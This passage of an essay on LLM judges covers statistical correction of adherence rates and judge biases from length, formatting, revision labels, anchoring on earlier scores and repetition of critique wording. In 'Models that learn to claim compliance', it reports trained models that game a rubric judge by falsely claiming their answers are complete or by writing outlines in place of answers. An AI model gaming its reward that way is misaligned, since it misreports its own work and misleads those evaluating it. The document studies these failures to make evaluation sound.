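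With three raters, the test's winning rate can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so a single rater can decide the outcome. The choice of tolerance can also decide it. When Almousa and colleagues tried 0.15 and 0.2, every model passed in every setting, including a small Llama model whose kappa with the majority was 0.42, so they used 0.1.

The usual advice is 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts. Experts cost more, so a researcher may accept a somewhat worse substitute. But this also gives a judge the most leeway on medical or legal points, where a wrong verdict may do the most harm.

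A pass means that the judge agrees with the other raters about as well as most of the raters do. It doesn't show whether the judge tends to give too much credit or too little. Three people who make occasional mistakes will credit some points too easily and others too reluctantly, and these errors partly cancel out in the adherence rate. If a judge's mistakes are mostly false credit, scoring more revisions won't cancel them out.

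### What judge errors do to an adherence rate

Suppose a reviser really addressed 60 of 100 points. The judge credits 95% of the addressed points and rejects 80% of the unaddressed ones.

| | Judge says "addressed" | Judge says "not addressed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really addressed | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Really not addressed | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The judge's verdicts are correct for 89 of 100 points. It wrongly marks eight points as addressed and three as not addressed, so the measured adherence rate is 65% instead of the true 60%.

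If *t* is the true rate, *a* the share of addressed points that the judge credits and *b* the share of unaddressed points that it rejects, the observed rate *r* is

$$r = a\,t + (1-b)(1-t)$$

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

$$t = \frac{r + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.45 / 0.75, which is 0.60.

The correction requires people to label a sample of points without seeing the judge's verdicts, because *a* and *b* can't be calculated from the judge's output alone. The sample also has to be large enough. If it contains 40 unaddressed points and the judge rejects 32, the estimate of *b* is 0.80, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.90. Putting the ends of that interval into the formula gives true rates of 50% and 65%. The correction moves the estimate in the right direction, but this 15-point range is wider than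 the five-point error the correction was meant to fix.

A poor judge makes this worse. If it credits 70% of addressed points and rejects only half of the unaddressed ones, the formula's denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes five percentage points in the corrected rate. The formula can also give a negative rate, which is impossible. With the judge from the table, an observed rate of 15% gives a corrected rate of −7%, because that judge should credit 20% of points even when none were addressed. A result far below zero suggests that the judge makes different errors on these revisions than it made on the labelled sample.

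Another method is to sample by verdict, as Kikuta did, and have people relabel some of the points the judge credited and some it rejected. The researcher estimates the share of each group that had been addressed and applies those shares to the judge's totals. In the table, 57 of the 65 credited points and 3 of the 35 rejected points had been addressed, which gives the true total of 60. This method can't produce a rate below zero or above 100%.

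However, those shares depend on how many points the revisions addressed, so they hold only for the set the sample came from. The values of *a* and *b* can carry over to a new set if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes there. Either way, the correction recovers only the rate that the human raters would have given, including any mistakes they would have made.

When the judge has the same error rates on two revisers, their order stays the same but the measured gap between them shrinks. With the judge from the table, a reviser with a true rate of 80% scores 80% and one with a true rate of 60% scores 65%, so a 20-point difference appears as 15. This is acceptable for a developer who only wants to know which reviser follows critiques better.

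### When the judge is easier on one reviser

The judge may rank revisers in the wrong order if it makes more mistakes on one reviser's work, perhaps because that reviser writes longer answers or repeats more of the critique. Suppose a second reviser also addresses 60% of the points, and the judge again credits 95% of those but rejects only 60% of the unaddressed ones. For every 100 points, the judge gives 57 correct credits and 16 false ones, so the second reviser scores 73%.

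| | First reviser | Second reviser |
|---|---|---|
| True adherence rate | 60% | 60% |
| Unaddressed points that the judge rejects | 80% | 60% |
| Score from the judge | 65% | 73% |
| Score after correcting both with the first reviser's error rates | 60% | 71% |
| Score after correcting each with its own error rates | 60% | 60% |

Two equally good revisers now appear eight points apart. Using the same correction for both widens the gap to almost 11 points, because the formula stretches all differences, including false ones. Only correcting each reviser's score with its own error rates removes the gap. Even if the second reviser were much worse, with a true rate of 50%, it would score 67.5%, ahead of the first reviser's 65%.

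Across both revisers, the judge is right on 85% of points, with a kappa of 0.68. Many papers would present this as good agreement, so readers who saw only a single agreement figure would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Almousa and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with human labels on about 400 comments to see whether both led to the same conclusions about how teachers respond to stronger and weaker students.

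| Share of comments | Stronger students | Weaker students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, labelled by people | 30.9% | 24.6% | −6.3 points |
| Praise, labelled by Gemini | 40.5% | 24.7% | −15.8 points |
| Mistakes, labelled by people | 16.4% | 22.8% | +6.4 points |
| Mistakes, labelled by Gemini | 15.3% | 16.1% | +0.8 points |

Almousa and colleagues conclude that Gemini, which had passed the alternative annotator test, recognised the same patterns as people. Its labels show differences between weaker and stronger students in the same directions as people's labels do, but the difference in praise is two and a half times as large and the difference in comments about mistakes almost disappears. Gemini's figure for praise was within 0.1 points of people's for the weaker students but almost ten points too high for the stronger ones.

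Anyone comparing revisers therefore needs human labels for each one, especially for the points it left unaddressed, because those are the points where a judge can give false credit. Even 40 unaddressed points per reviser are barely enough to distinguish a judge that rejects 80% of them from one that rejects 60%. Good revisers leave few such points, so if a reviser addresses 90% of its points, people have to label about 400 randomly chosen points to find 40 that it missed.

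## Judge bias from length, visible change and the label "revised"

A judge may give one reviser more false credit than another because that reviser writes longer texts or visibly changes more of the original. Its scores may also shift if the prompt calls the text a revision or includes an earlier version's score. None of this affects whether the revision addressed a point. Researchers have tested length many times and the revision label in a few experiments, but they have hardly tested visible change.

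### When longer revisions deserve more credit

A judge that credits longer revisions more often may be right. For example, a drug-trial summary that gives the sample size and explains the dropouts will usually be longer than one that does neither, and it deserves the higher adherence rate. When a critique asks for text to be cut, such as the cure claim, following it makes the revision shorter.

To detect length bias, a researcher has to change the length of a revision without changing whether it meets each point. They could lengthen the empty sentence in (d) to "the various reasons why patients in the control group dropped out before the trial ended are explained in full". The longer sentence still gives no reason, so a judge that scores the short one "no" and the long one "yes" was probably influenced by the extra words. The test has to exclude point (c), because padding can push a summary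 over 100 words.

A few changed verdicts are weak evidence of length bias, since judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical text. Suppose a judge sees 100 unaddressed points, each in a short and a padded revision. It credits 12 points in both versions, 9 only in the padded one and 3 only in the short one, so its false credit rate is 15% for the short revisions and 21% for the padded ones. But even if length made no difference, 12 changed verdicts would split 9 to 3 or more unevenly about 15% of the time, so the researcher would need more points before attributing the increase to padding.

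### Evidence on padded answers

The best-known early test of length bias is in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding anything, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so an answer with five items now had ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two. All three judges declared a tie when shown two identical answers, so they weren't picking at random.

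Those models are long obsolete, and later results are mixed. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) padded the worse of two answers with redundant phrases and checked whether six judges changed their choice. The judges kept it in 88–98% of cases, compared with 97–99.9% when they judged the same pair again without padding. The answers in each pair differed clearly in quality, which probably made the padding easier to resist. As the padding grew, some judges turned against the longer answers and others liked them more.

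In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six judges score single answers from 1 to 10. Most scored padded answers slightly lower than clean ones, with GPT-4o's average falling from 9.12 to 8.78. The researchers suggest that the judges treated extra words as a lack of clarity because the scoring guide stressed correctness and relevance.

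Such a small drop is hard to interpret, though, because the test used only 50 questions and kept a padded answer only if a GPT-4o judge had already given it at least 9. These padded answers averaged 8.78 in the final test, so GPT-4o's scores for them had fallen by at least 0.22 points on average since the first scoring. Some of the 0.34-point gap may come from that shift.

Soumik (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Judging the Judges*, showing five judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one about 2.8 times as long as the other. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so 0 means no overall preference.

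| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could easily be chance, while Llama's net difference of 22 pairs is unlikely to be. Soumik also made 25 pairs in which the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that favoured padding could detect missing content when comparing against a complete answer.

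In all four studies, judges decided which answer was better or how good an answer was. Marking padding down is reasonable in such judgments, because a reader has to get through it. When a judge scores adherence, however, padding should not move the score in either direction. A summary that gives the sample size meets point (a) however many words surround the number, and a judge that overlooks the number in a long paragraph gives a false denial. A judge that has learned to penalize padding may therefore score padded revisions too low instead of too high.

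### Rewriting that leaves the point unmet

Some revisions change a lot without fixing anything, like GPT-5.2's successive answers about side jobs. It is unclear how often judges wrongly give credit for such changes, and I found no direct test of this on pairs of an original text and its revision.

The closest work, *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), audits models that judge whether an edited image follows an instruction. It points out that this judgment involves the location and extent of the edit, and describes cues tied to the edited region as largely unexplored.

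Indirect evidence suggests that rewording alone can change a verdict. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), language models reviewed scientific papers rewritten to sound either more or less confident. For 21.0% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the more confident version, and for 2.8% it accepted only the less confident one.

That preference could count against a good revision. In point (b), the editor asks the model to withdraw a claim, so a summary with that change will sound less confident than one that still includes the promise of a cure.

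Formatting has a similar effect. Soumik gave his judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale as before, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it in 73–97% of them. A reviser that turns paragraphs into bullet points might therefore get a better rating without fixing anything.

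The judge did not know in either experiment that one text was a revision of the other. The results concern a preference for a certain style, which a judge could have without giving credit for change itself.

A direct test would vary the amount of rewriting and the status of the point separately. For point (b), it needs four revisions of the same summary, all about equally long:

| | Still claims a cure | No longer claims a cure |
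|---|---|---|
| Light edit | "cures" becomes "effectively cures" | "cures" becomes "eased symptoms in" |
| Heavy rewrite | Every sentence is new, and one says that the drug "rids patients of the disease" | Every sentence is new, and none claims a cure |

If the judge credits visible change, it will give more false credit to the heavy rewrites in the first column than to the light edits. The second column shows whether heavy rewriting also makes the judge miss real fixes. The test should also include an unchanged copy of the original as a baseline.

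The test needs a fair number of texts. If a judge gives false credit to 10% of light edits and 20% of heavy rewrites, 50 separate examples of each leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the 10-point difference. With 200 of each, the margin is about 7 points.

Someone also has to establish the correct verdicts. One way is to use tasks whose requirements a program can check, as Guey and Bougault (2026) did in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. The program confirmed that a draft broke a requirement and that a proposed edit fixed it, and a model then accepted or rejected the edit.

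To test for bias from visible change, the researcher would add light and heavy edits that the program confirms still fail. The researcher should also ask the judge whether the edit meets the requirement, not whether to accept it, because an edit can meet the requirement and still have another flaw. When models in the original study rejected a working fix to their own draft, 97% of their stated reasons pointed to a flaw.

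A program can only check simple requirements, such as word counts. Judges may be misled more often on points that depend on meaning, such as (b). Part of the test would therefore still need human raters who don't know which edits are light and which are heavy.

### What a diff shows and what it leaves out

A diff exposes unchanged copies, and it also lets the judge confirm that a reviser deleted something.

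But a diff leaves out whatever stayed the same, including unfixed mistakes. Suppose the drug-trial summary is titled "A cure at last" and the model deletes only the sentence about curing. The diff shows the deletion but not the title, so a judge that relies on the diff sees the cure claim removed even though it remains in the title.

A diff also becomes less useful the more a reviser rewrites, which is when a judge needs help telling whether the changes fixed the problem. If the reviser moves a paragraph, many diff tools show a deletion and an addition, even if every word is the same. If the reviser rewrites the whole summary, the diff marks every line, and the judge learns only that a lot has changed.

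The judge can give two verdicts, first from the revision alone and then, in a separate request, from both versions and the diff. A person then looks at the points where the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of requests, and it won't catch a mistake that the judge makes both times. Running the four-cell test with and without a diff would show whether the extra request is worth it.

### Telling the judge that a text is a revision

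Ye and colleagues introduced the term *refinement-aware bias* for a change in score caused by the judge knowing that a text has been refined. They used 500 questions that left room for better answers. Each model answered the questions, polished its own answers and scored each polished answer twice from 1 to 10. It saw only the polished answer the first time, and the second time it also saw the conversation that led to it, including the original answer and the request to polish it.

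| Judge | Polished answer alone | With the history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |

Ye and colleagues write that judges consistently scored refined answers higher, but their averages don't support this. Four judges gave higher scores with the history and two gave lower ones, and the average change across all six is almost zero. Their main measure is the percentage size of the change, from about 1% to 6%, which doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. In their worked example, GPT-4o gives the polished answer 7 points alone and 8 with the history, although on average it gave lower scores with the history.

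The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the label, because a judge that sees the history can compare the two answers. A weak original may make the polished answer look better or remind the judge of a gap that is still there.

Adding only a label is a cleaner method. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) appended a note such as "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined" and left the answer itself unchanged. The note was one of seven kinds of irrelevant cue they tested on seven judges, along with supposed authorship, praise from other reviewers and extra length. Negative cues caused large penalties, positive cues had a narrower range of effects, and many cues did not change the score.

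In three open models, Xu and colleagues also found patterns of internal activity that correlated with biased scores. Adding such a pattern to the model's activity reproduced the biased scores on clean inputs, and subtracting it restored the original scores on biased ones. A simple predictor based on these patterns could, to some extent, predict unfairly low scores on new benchmarks. This might eventually help developers detect such scores, but only with a judge whose internal activity they can read.

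### A low earlier score

In a revision loop, the prompt often contains more than the word "revision", such as the attempt number or the previous attempt's score. Numbers like these easily influence people, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

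Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score has a similar effect on judges. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of decent but not exceptional quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5 in three conditions:

- The prompt contained no information about earlier versions.
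- The prompt contained only the information that the text was a revision.
- The prompt also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score below 4, the mark needed for acceptance.

The text was identical each time, and the researchers drew the earlier score at random, so the score contained no information about quality. Nothing shown to the judge indicated that the score was random. The table compares the third condition with the first.

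| Judge | Change in score | Change in acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average fell for all eight judges. The 95% interval lay entirely below zero for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, though two of those seven drops were tiny. The experiment's 192,000 requests covered only 20 texts, so the researchers based their intervals on the variation between texts. Claude's interval is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25.

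The drop also varied by type of text, averaging about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing but only 0.05 for code review. Most of the texts with middling scores also lost points, so the drops can't be due only to texts that started near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

Scores generally fell further when judges were given the revision label, attempt number and earlier score than when they were given the label alone. On one creative text, chosen because the effect was strong there, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no information, 4.80 with the label and 4.36 with all three. The label accounts for almost a third of the total drop. The rest can't be attributed to the earlier score alone, because the attempt number was added at the same time.

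It is also unclear how much the value of the earlier score matters. On the creative text, GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same score whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one of the summaries, each additional point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27. The first result looks like a general tendency to give lower scores to texts that have failed before, while the second looks more like ordinary anchoring.

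Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted each message into one of three categories, and these labels served as the correct answers. An older model had labelled about half of the messages wrongly, and GPT-4.1 then judged them again.

GPT-4.1 correctly classified 21.6% of the 222 messages that the older model had got wrong when the prompt gave no information about the first attempt. With only the revision label added, it classified 23.0% correctly, which is three more messages. When the prompt included the older model's wrong category, it classified 11.3% correctly.

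The other 219 messages had correct labels, so the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a false label for each. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without the false label, it changed 17 to match that label.

The first experiment measured quality ratings and the second sorted messages into categories, so neither measured verdicts on whether a revision addressed a point. The category test is closer, since a verdict of yes, partly or no is also a choice between categories. It suggests that a judge that sees the earlier verdict "not addressed" will repeat it too often, which would cause false denials and extra rounds of revision. An earlier "addressed" might cause false credit in the same way, for instance after a later revision has undone the fix. The scoring experiment provides no evidence on this, because all its earlier scores were below the acceptance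 mark.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest protection is to leave the attempt number, the earlier score and the word "revision" out of the judge's prompt. In the comparison between conditions, the judges' scores fell when this information was present. In a revision loop, each verdict should also come from a fresh request, because otherwise the earlier verdicts stay in the conversation.

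The label "revised" is harder to hide completely when judging adherence than when judging quality, because a judge that reads the critique can infer that the text is a revision. But if each point has already been turned into a question, such as "Does the summary state how many patients took part?", the judge often needs neither the critique nor the original. Opening notes such as "I have addressed all your comments" and file names like "summary_v3" also reveal that the text is a revision, and should be removed before judging.

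**Instructions to the judge.** Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on one summary with GPT-4.1. One required a step-by-step analysis before the score, and the other warned the judge to ignore earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision labels.

| Prompt | No information | Revision label, attempt number and earlier score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
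| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

The warning did not reduce the total effect, and step-by-step analysis increased it. With the standard prompt, the same summary would on average pass the mark of 4 without the extra information and fail with it. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but including one still did. A developer who compared only low and high earlier scores would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

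The warning worked better on the marketing messages. When the researchers supplied a wrong category for messages that the older model had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed at 74.4%, and the model changed 7 of 163 correct answers to the wrong category. With step-by-step analysis, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.6%. A warning is easy to add and worth trying where the information has to stay in the prompt, but one summary and one set of messages are too little evidence to rely on.

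In Soumik's tests, step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 7.3 percentage points. A judge that agrees with people more often overall may still be influenced by an earlier score.

**Length-matched controls.** To check for length bias, a researcher can pair each real fix with an equally long addition that doesn't address the point. For (d), the fix might be "Seven control patients moved away and five found the visits too long," and the control might be "All control patients saw the same doctors at visits in four clinics." Both have twelve words, so a judge that credits both can't be responding to the reason.

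Padded versions of the same revision are also useful for testing a judge, because one that notices missing content may still favour padding. In Soumik's results, Llama 3.3-70B usually recognised the complete answer when the other was cut off, but strongly preferred padded answers to concise ones with the same content.

Some researchers instead correct for length after judging. Soumik mentions the length-controlled win rates that Dubois and colleagues proposed in 2024. This kind of correction could distort adherence scores, because a revision that grew longer by adding what the critic asked for would lose some credit.

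Using several judges may not help much either. Three of Soumik's five judges preferred padded answers and all five leaned towards markdown, so a majority vote could keep both biases. Gao and colleagues recommend panels of judges, better prompts and automatic checks for bias, but didn't test any of these.

**Required quotes.** If the judge has to quote the words that meet the request, extra length and new wording should matter less. For (d), the quote has to contain a reason, which rewriting elsewhere can't supply. This is an argument from how the method works, since I found no test of whether quoting reduces any of these biases. The researcher could test it by running the four-cell test with and without the quote requirement. That would also show how judges handle requests to remove a claim, where a heavy rewrite gives them plenty of new text to quote but none of it proves that the claim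 is gone.

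## Judge bias toward revisions that repeat the critique's wording

To score point (d), a judge might get the question "Does the summary state at least one reason why control patients dropped out?" The revised summary contains the words "the reasons why control patients dropped out are explained", which match five consecutive words of the question and also mention reasons. A judge that takes this match as proof wrongly gives credit, because the summary states no reason.

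Matching wording is easy to rely on because it often does show that the revision addressed the point. A writer who adds the missing reasons for dropout will probably mention "control patients" who "dropped out". But the writer could also write "Seven people on placebo quit after moving away", which gives a reason (assuming the control group took a placebo) in almost entirely different words. A judge that looks for the editor's terms may answer "no", which is a false denial.

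The pattern reverses when a critique asks for something to be removed. "No patient was cured" repeats the editor's word from point (b) but doesn't claim a cure, while "rids patients of the disease" claims one without using the word. A judge that searched for "cure" would wrongly fail the first revision and pass the second.

No published experiment appears to have tested how verdicts change when a critique's wording is added to or removed from a revision. The nearest evidence comes from search engines and from models trained on rubric scores, and it may not fully apply to revisions.

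### Query words in irrelevant passages

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) had nine language models rate how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). They inserted each of 53 queries into its own passage of 100 random words. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these nonsense passages as perfectly relevant. It made fewer such errors with two longer prompts, and GPT-4o made few of them.

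The researchers also inserted queries into real passages that both people and the model had rated irrelevant. The models made errors more often on these passages, but GPT-4 usually gave them only a 1 ("related"). A judge that can answer "partly" might similarly give that answer for the empty sentence in (d).

GPT-4's ordinary mistakes, on passages nobody had altered, follow a similar pattern:

| GPT-4's verdict on the passage | Average share of the query's words in the passage |
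|---|---|
| Wrongly rated relevant | 80% |
| Correctly rated relevant | 74% |
| Correctly rated irrelevant | 69% |
| Wrongly rated irrelevant | 67% |

The last row comes closest to being evidence of false denial, but the difference from the correctly accepted passages is only seven points, and the passages may have differed in other ways.

Tamber and Lin (2025) found almost none of this effect in *Illusions of Relevance*. They put the query or its keywords up to three times at the start of irrelevant or scrambled passages. GPT-4o gave a score of 2 or 3 to at most 1.0% of the passages in any condition, and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B did so for at most 2.9%. These figures leave out passages that scored 1, the most common wrong score when Alaofi and colleagues used real passages.

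A query dropped into unrelated text is also easier to dismiss than the sentence in (d), which is grammatical, on topic and claims to do what the editor asked. Alaofi and colleagues did test a bare claim, by starting each passage with the claim that it contained the exact answer. This worked less well than inserting the query, and most of the larger models gave every random passage a 0.

Their results also show why good agreement with human ratings is not enough. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 agreed with human ratings about as well as people agree with one another, but with that same prompt it accepted a quarter of the nonsense.

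### Models that learn to claim compliance

More recently, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small models on science questions in two stages. Each small model first learned to imitate example answers written by a larger model that could see each question's rubric. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for answers that a judge, Qwen3-32B, scored highly against the rubric.

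Although the small model was never given a rubric, it learned to claim that its answers met one. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from physics, it wrote that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived", that the answer had at least 7,000 words and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks. A model trained by a different method wrote out actual formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

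After 600 training steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers. The researchers sent the flagged answers back to the same judge, told it not to give credit just for claiming to be correct or compliant, and required a quotation for each criterion about content. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

Some of that fall could come from excessive strictness. The other model's drop of only 0.005 doesn't rule this out, because the search had flagged just 1.7% of its answers. The rest kept their old scores, so its average could hardly have fallen whatever the judge did.

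In another run, Wang and colleagues no longer told the larger model to maximise its score. The small model then learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it produced instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. In the drug-trial summary, the equivalent would be a sentence such as "Explain why control patients dropped out" in place of the explanation.

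*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term *vacuous credit* for credit given for content that is missing from a response. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

To measure the problem, they had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each of 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. In one copy, it removed everything that met the criterion but kept the generic statements around it, and in the other, it removed generic statements but kept the required content. The table gives the share of credited criteria that the judge still credited after each edit.

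| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the content that the criterion asked for reduced the credit GPT-4o-mini gave by only 11 percentage points more than deleting filler did. Some of the remaining credit may have been fair because the edits left traces of the required content, but this seems unlikely for most of the 1,000 responses.

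*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much false credit looks like point (d). The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used for training credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. GPT-5.4 described the error in each case, and the researchers grouped the descriptions. In 21.1% of cases, the response only matched the criterion's topic. In another 16.6%, it made the main claim but left out the required reason, contrast or qualification. In the largest group, 32.9% of cases, it met only one of two requirements joined by "and".

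GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was almost the same. A better judge therefore produces fewer cases like (d), but they still make up about the same share of its errors.

False denial was less common than false credit in this study. Measured against the majority verdict of the three stronger models, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of all science criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 5.5% and wrongly rejected 2.4%.

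None of these experiments isolates the effect of repeating the critique's wording. The models in training weren't shown the rubric, so they couldn't copy it and relied on general claims and topical phrases. But a reviser is given the critique and can easily repeat its exact words.

Giving a judge the rubric can also make the judge easier to mislead. *Curse of Knowledge*, a 2025 study, tested judges given extra material, including a rubric. On ordinary answers, the rubric changed three judges' accuracy by between −0.25 and +3.28 percentage points. On answers altered to mislead the judges, the extra material made them less accurate.

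### When the feedback and the scoring question share their words

How much a reviser can gain by repeating the feedback's wording probably depends on where that wording comes from. In the guided setting of Lee and colleagues, a reviser that copies the feedback also copies most of the scoring question.

Chen and colleagues have a model write the feedback from the judge's explanation of why the report missed a criterion. This loosens the link but doesn't remove it, since the model also sees the criterion. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) loosens it further by having a judge with the rubric name one to three broad aspects to improve, which a separate request without the rubric turns into feedback. In one condition, Yen and colleagues tell the model only that its attempt failed.

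Here is roughly what each design might produce for point (d):

| Source of the wording | Possible feedback |
|---|---|
| The scoring question | "The summary should state at least one reason why control patients dropped out." |
| The judge's explanation | "You mention that people left the control group, but I can't tell what happened." |
| A broad aspect | "Support your main statements with an explanation." |
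| Pass or fail only | "This attempt failed." |

The first message gives the reviser almost every word the judge will look for, and the last gives none of them. This is a reason to expect different amounts of false credit, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

Comparing adherence rates across the designs wouldn't show whether judges have this bias, because the first message is also the most informative. When Yen and colleagues gave critics the grading rubric, models repaired far more of the requirements they had failed. Shared wording could account for some of that gain, but the more likely explanation is that the critics knew what was missing.

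There is also some indirect evidence that an echo is not enough by itself. Over five answers, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 percentage points on the checklists of Lee and colleagues, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 28.7. A small model can copy a sentence, so if copying reliably earned credit, Llama could have gained much more. (It may simply not have copied much.)

A researcher could measure this bias on the same benchmark with little extra work, by taking the revisions written with only half of the checklist as feedback and scoring them again with reworded questions. If the score dropped by 6 points on the half used as feedback and by 2 points on the withheld half, the 2 points would be the general effect of new wording on the judge, because the reviser had no wording to copy for the withheld half. The remaining drop of about 4 points on the feedback half would probably come from shared wording.

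### A test with four versions of one revision

To measure echo directly, a researcher can write four versions of the drug-trial summary that differ in one sentence:

| Version | Sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fix with echo | "Seven control patients dropped out after moving away, and five because visits took too long." | Yes |
| Fix without echo | "Seven people on placebo quit after moving away, and five because visits took too long." | Yes |
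| Empty echo | "The reasons why control patients dropped out during the trial are explained in this summary." | No |
| Empty claim without echo | "This summary covers what led people on placebo to quit before the trial had ended." | No |

All four sentences have 15 words, so length can't explain a difference. The same exercise has to cover many points from many critiques, since one summary provides little evidence about a judge.

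If the judge credits the empty echo more often than the empty claim in other words, it is giving false credit for the editor's wording. If it credits the fix with the echo more often than the fix without it, it is giving real fixes too little credit when they use other words. Comparing the fix with the echo to the empty echo shows whether the judge responds to the reasons when both sentences use the editor's terms. The hardest comparison is between the fix without the echo and the empty echo, because the sentence that repeats the editor's wording is the one that fixes nothing. If the judge credits the empty echo more often in that comparison, it is relying mainly on the wording.

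Suppose the judge answers "yes" at these rates:

| | Critique's words present | Critique's words absent |
|---|---|---|
| Point met | 96% | 84% |
| Point not met | 30% | 12% |

Suppose two revisers each address 60 of 100 points, but one always echoes the critique and the other never does. The first scores 0.96 × 60 + 0.30 × 40, or 69.6%. The second scores 0.84 × 60 + 0.12 × 40, or 55.2%, which is more than 14 percentage points lower even though the two are equally good.

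The usual accuracy check would miss this bias, because the judge is right on 85.6% of points for both revisers. Its errors differ, though, in that it credits the first reviser for too many unmet points and denies the second credit for too many met ones. An average over mixed revisions can also hide the bias, since a reviser that repeated the critique's wording half the time, whether or not it had met the point, would score 62.4%, close to the true 60%.

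Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. A fifth version with an unrelated sentence would show how much credit the empty claim gets for its topic or its promise. A second run with a reworded question would test whether the judge was matching words in its prompt. If the empty echo's advantage shrinks, it was. If the advantage stays the same, the judge is probably accepting the claim for another reason.

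A careful reader needs to check the versions that don't repeat the critique's wording, because rewording can introduce errors. For example, "people on placebo" is wrong if the control group received an older drug, and a judge would then be right to reject it.

### Remedies

**Rewording the question.** The question for (d) could become "Does the summary say what made anyone on placebo leave the trial?", which shares few words with the empty echo. *PReMISE* (2026) includes a usable prompt for this kind of rewording. In the paper, a model rewrites each rubric definition in new words without adding or removing requirements, and the new text replaces the old during scoring. The original critique also has to be kept out of the judge's prompt, because it would bring the matching words back.

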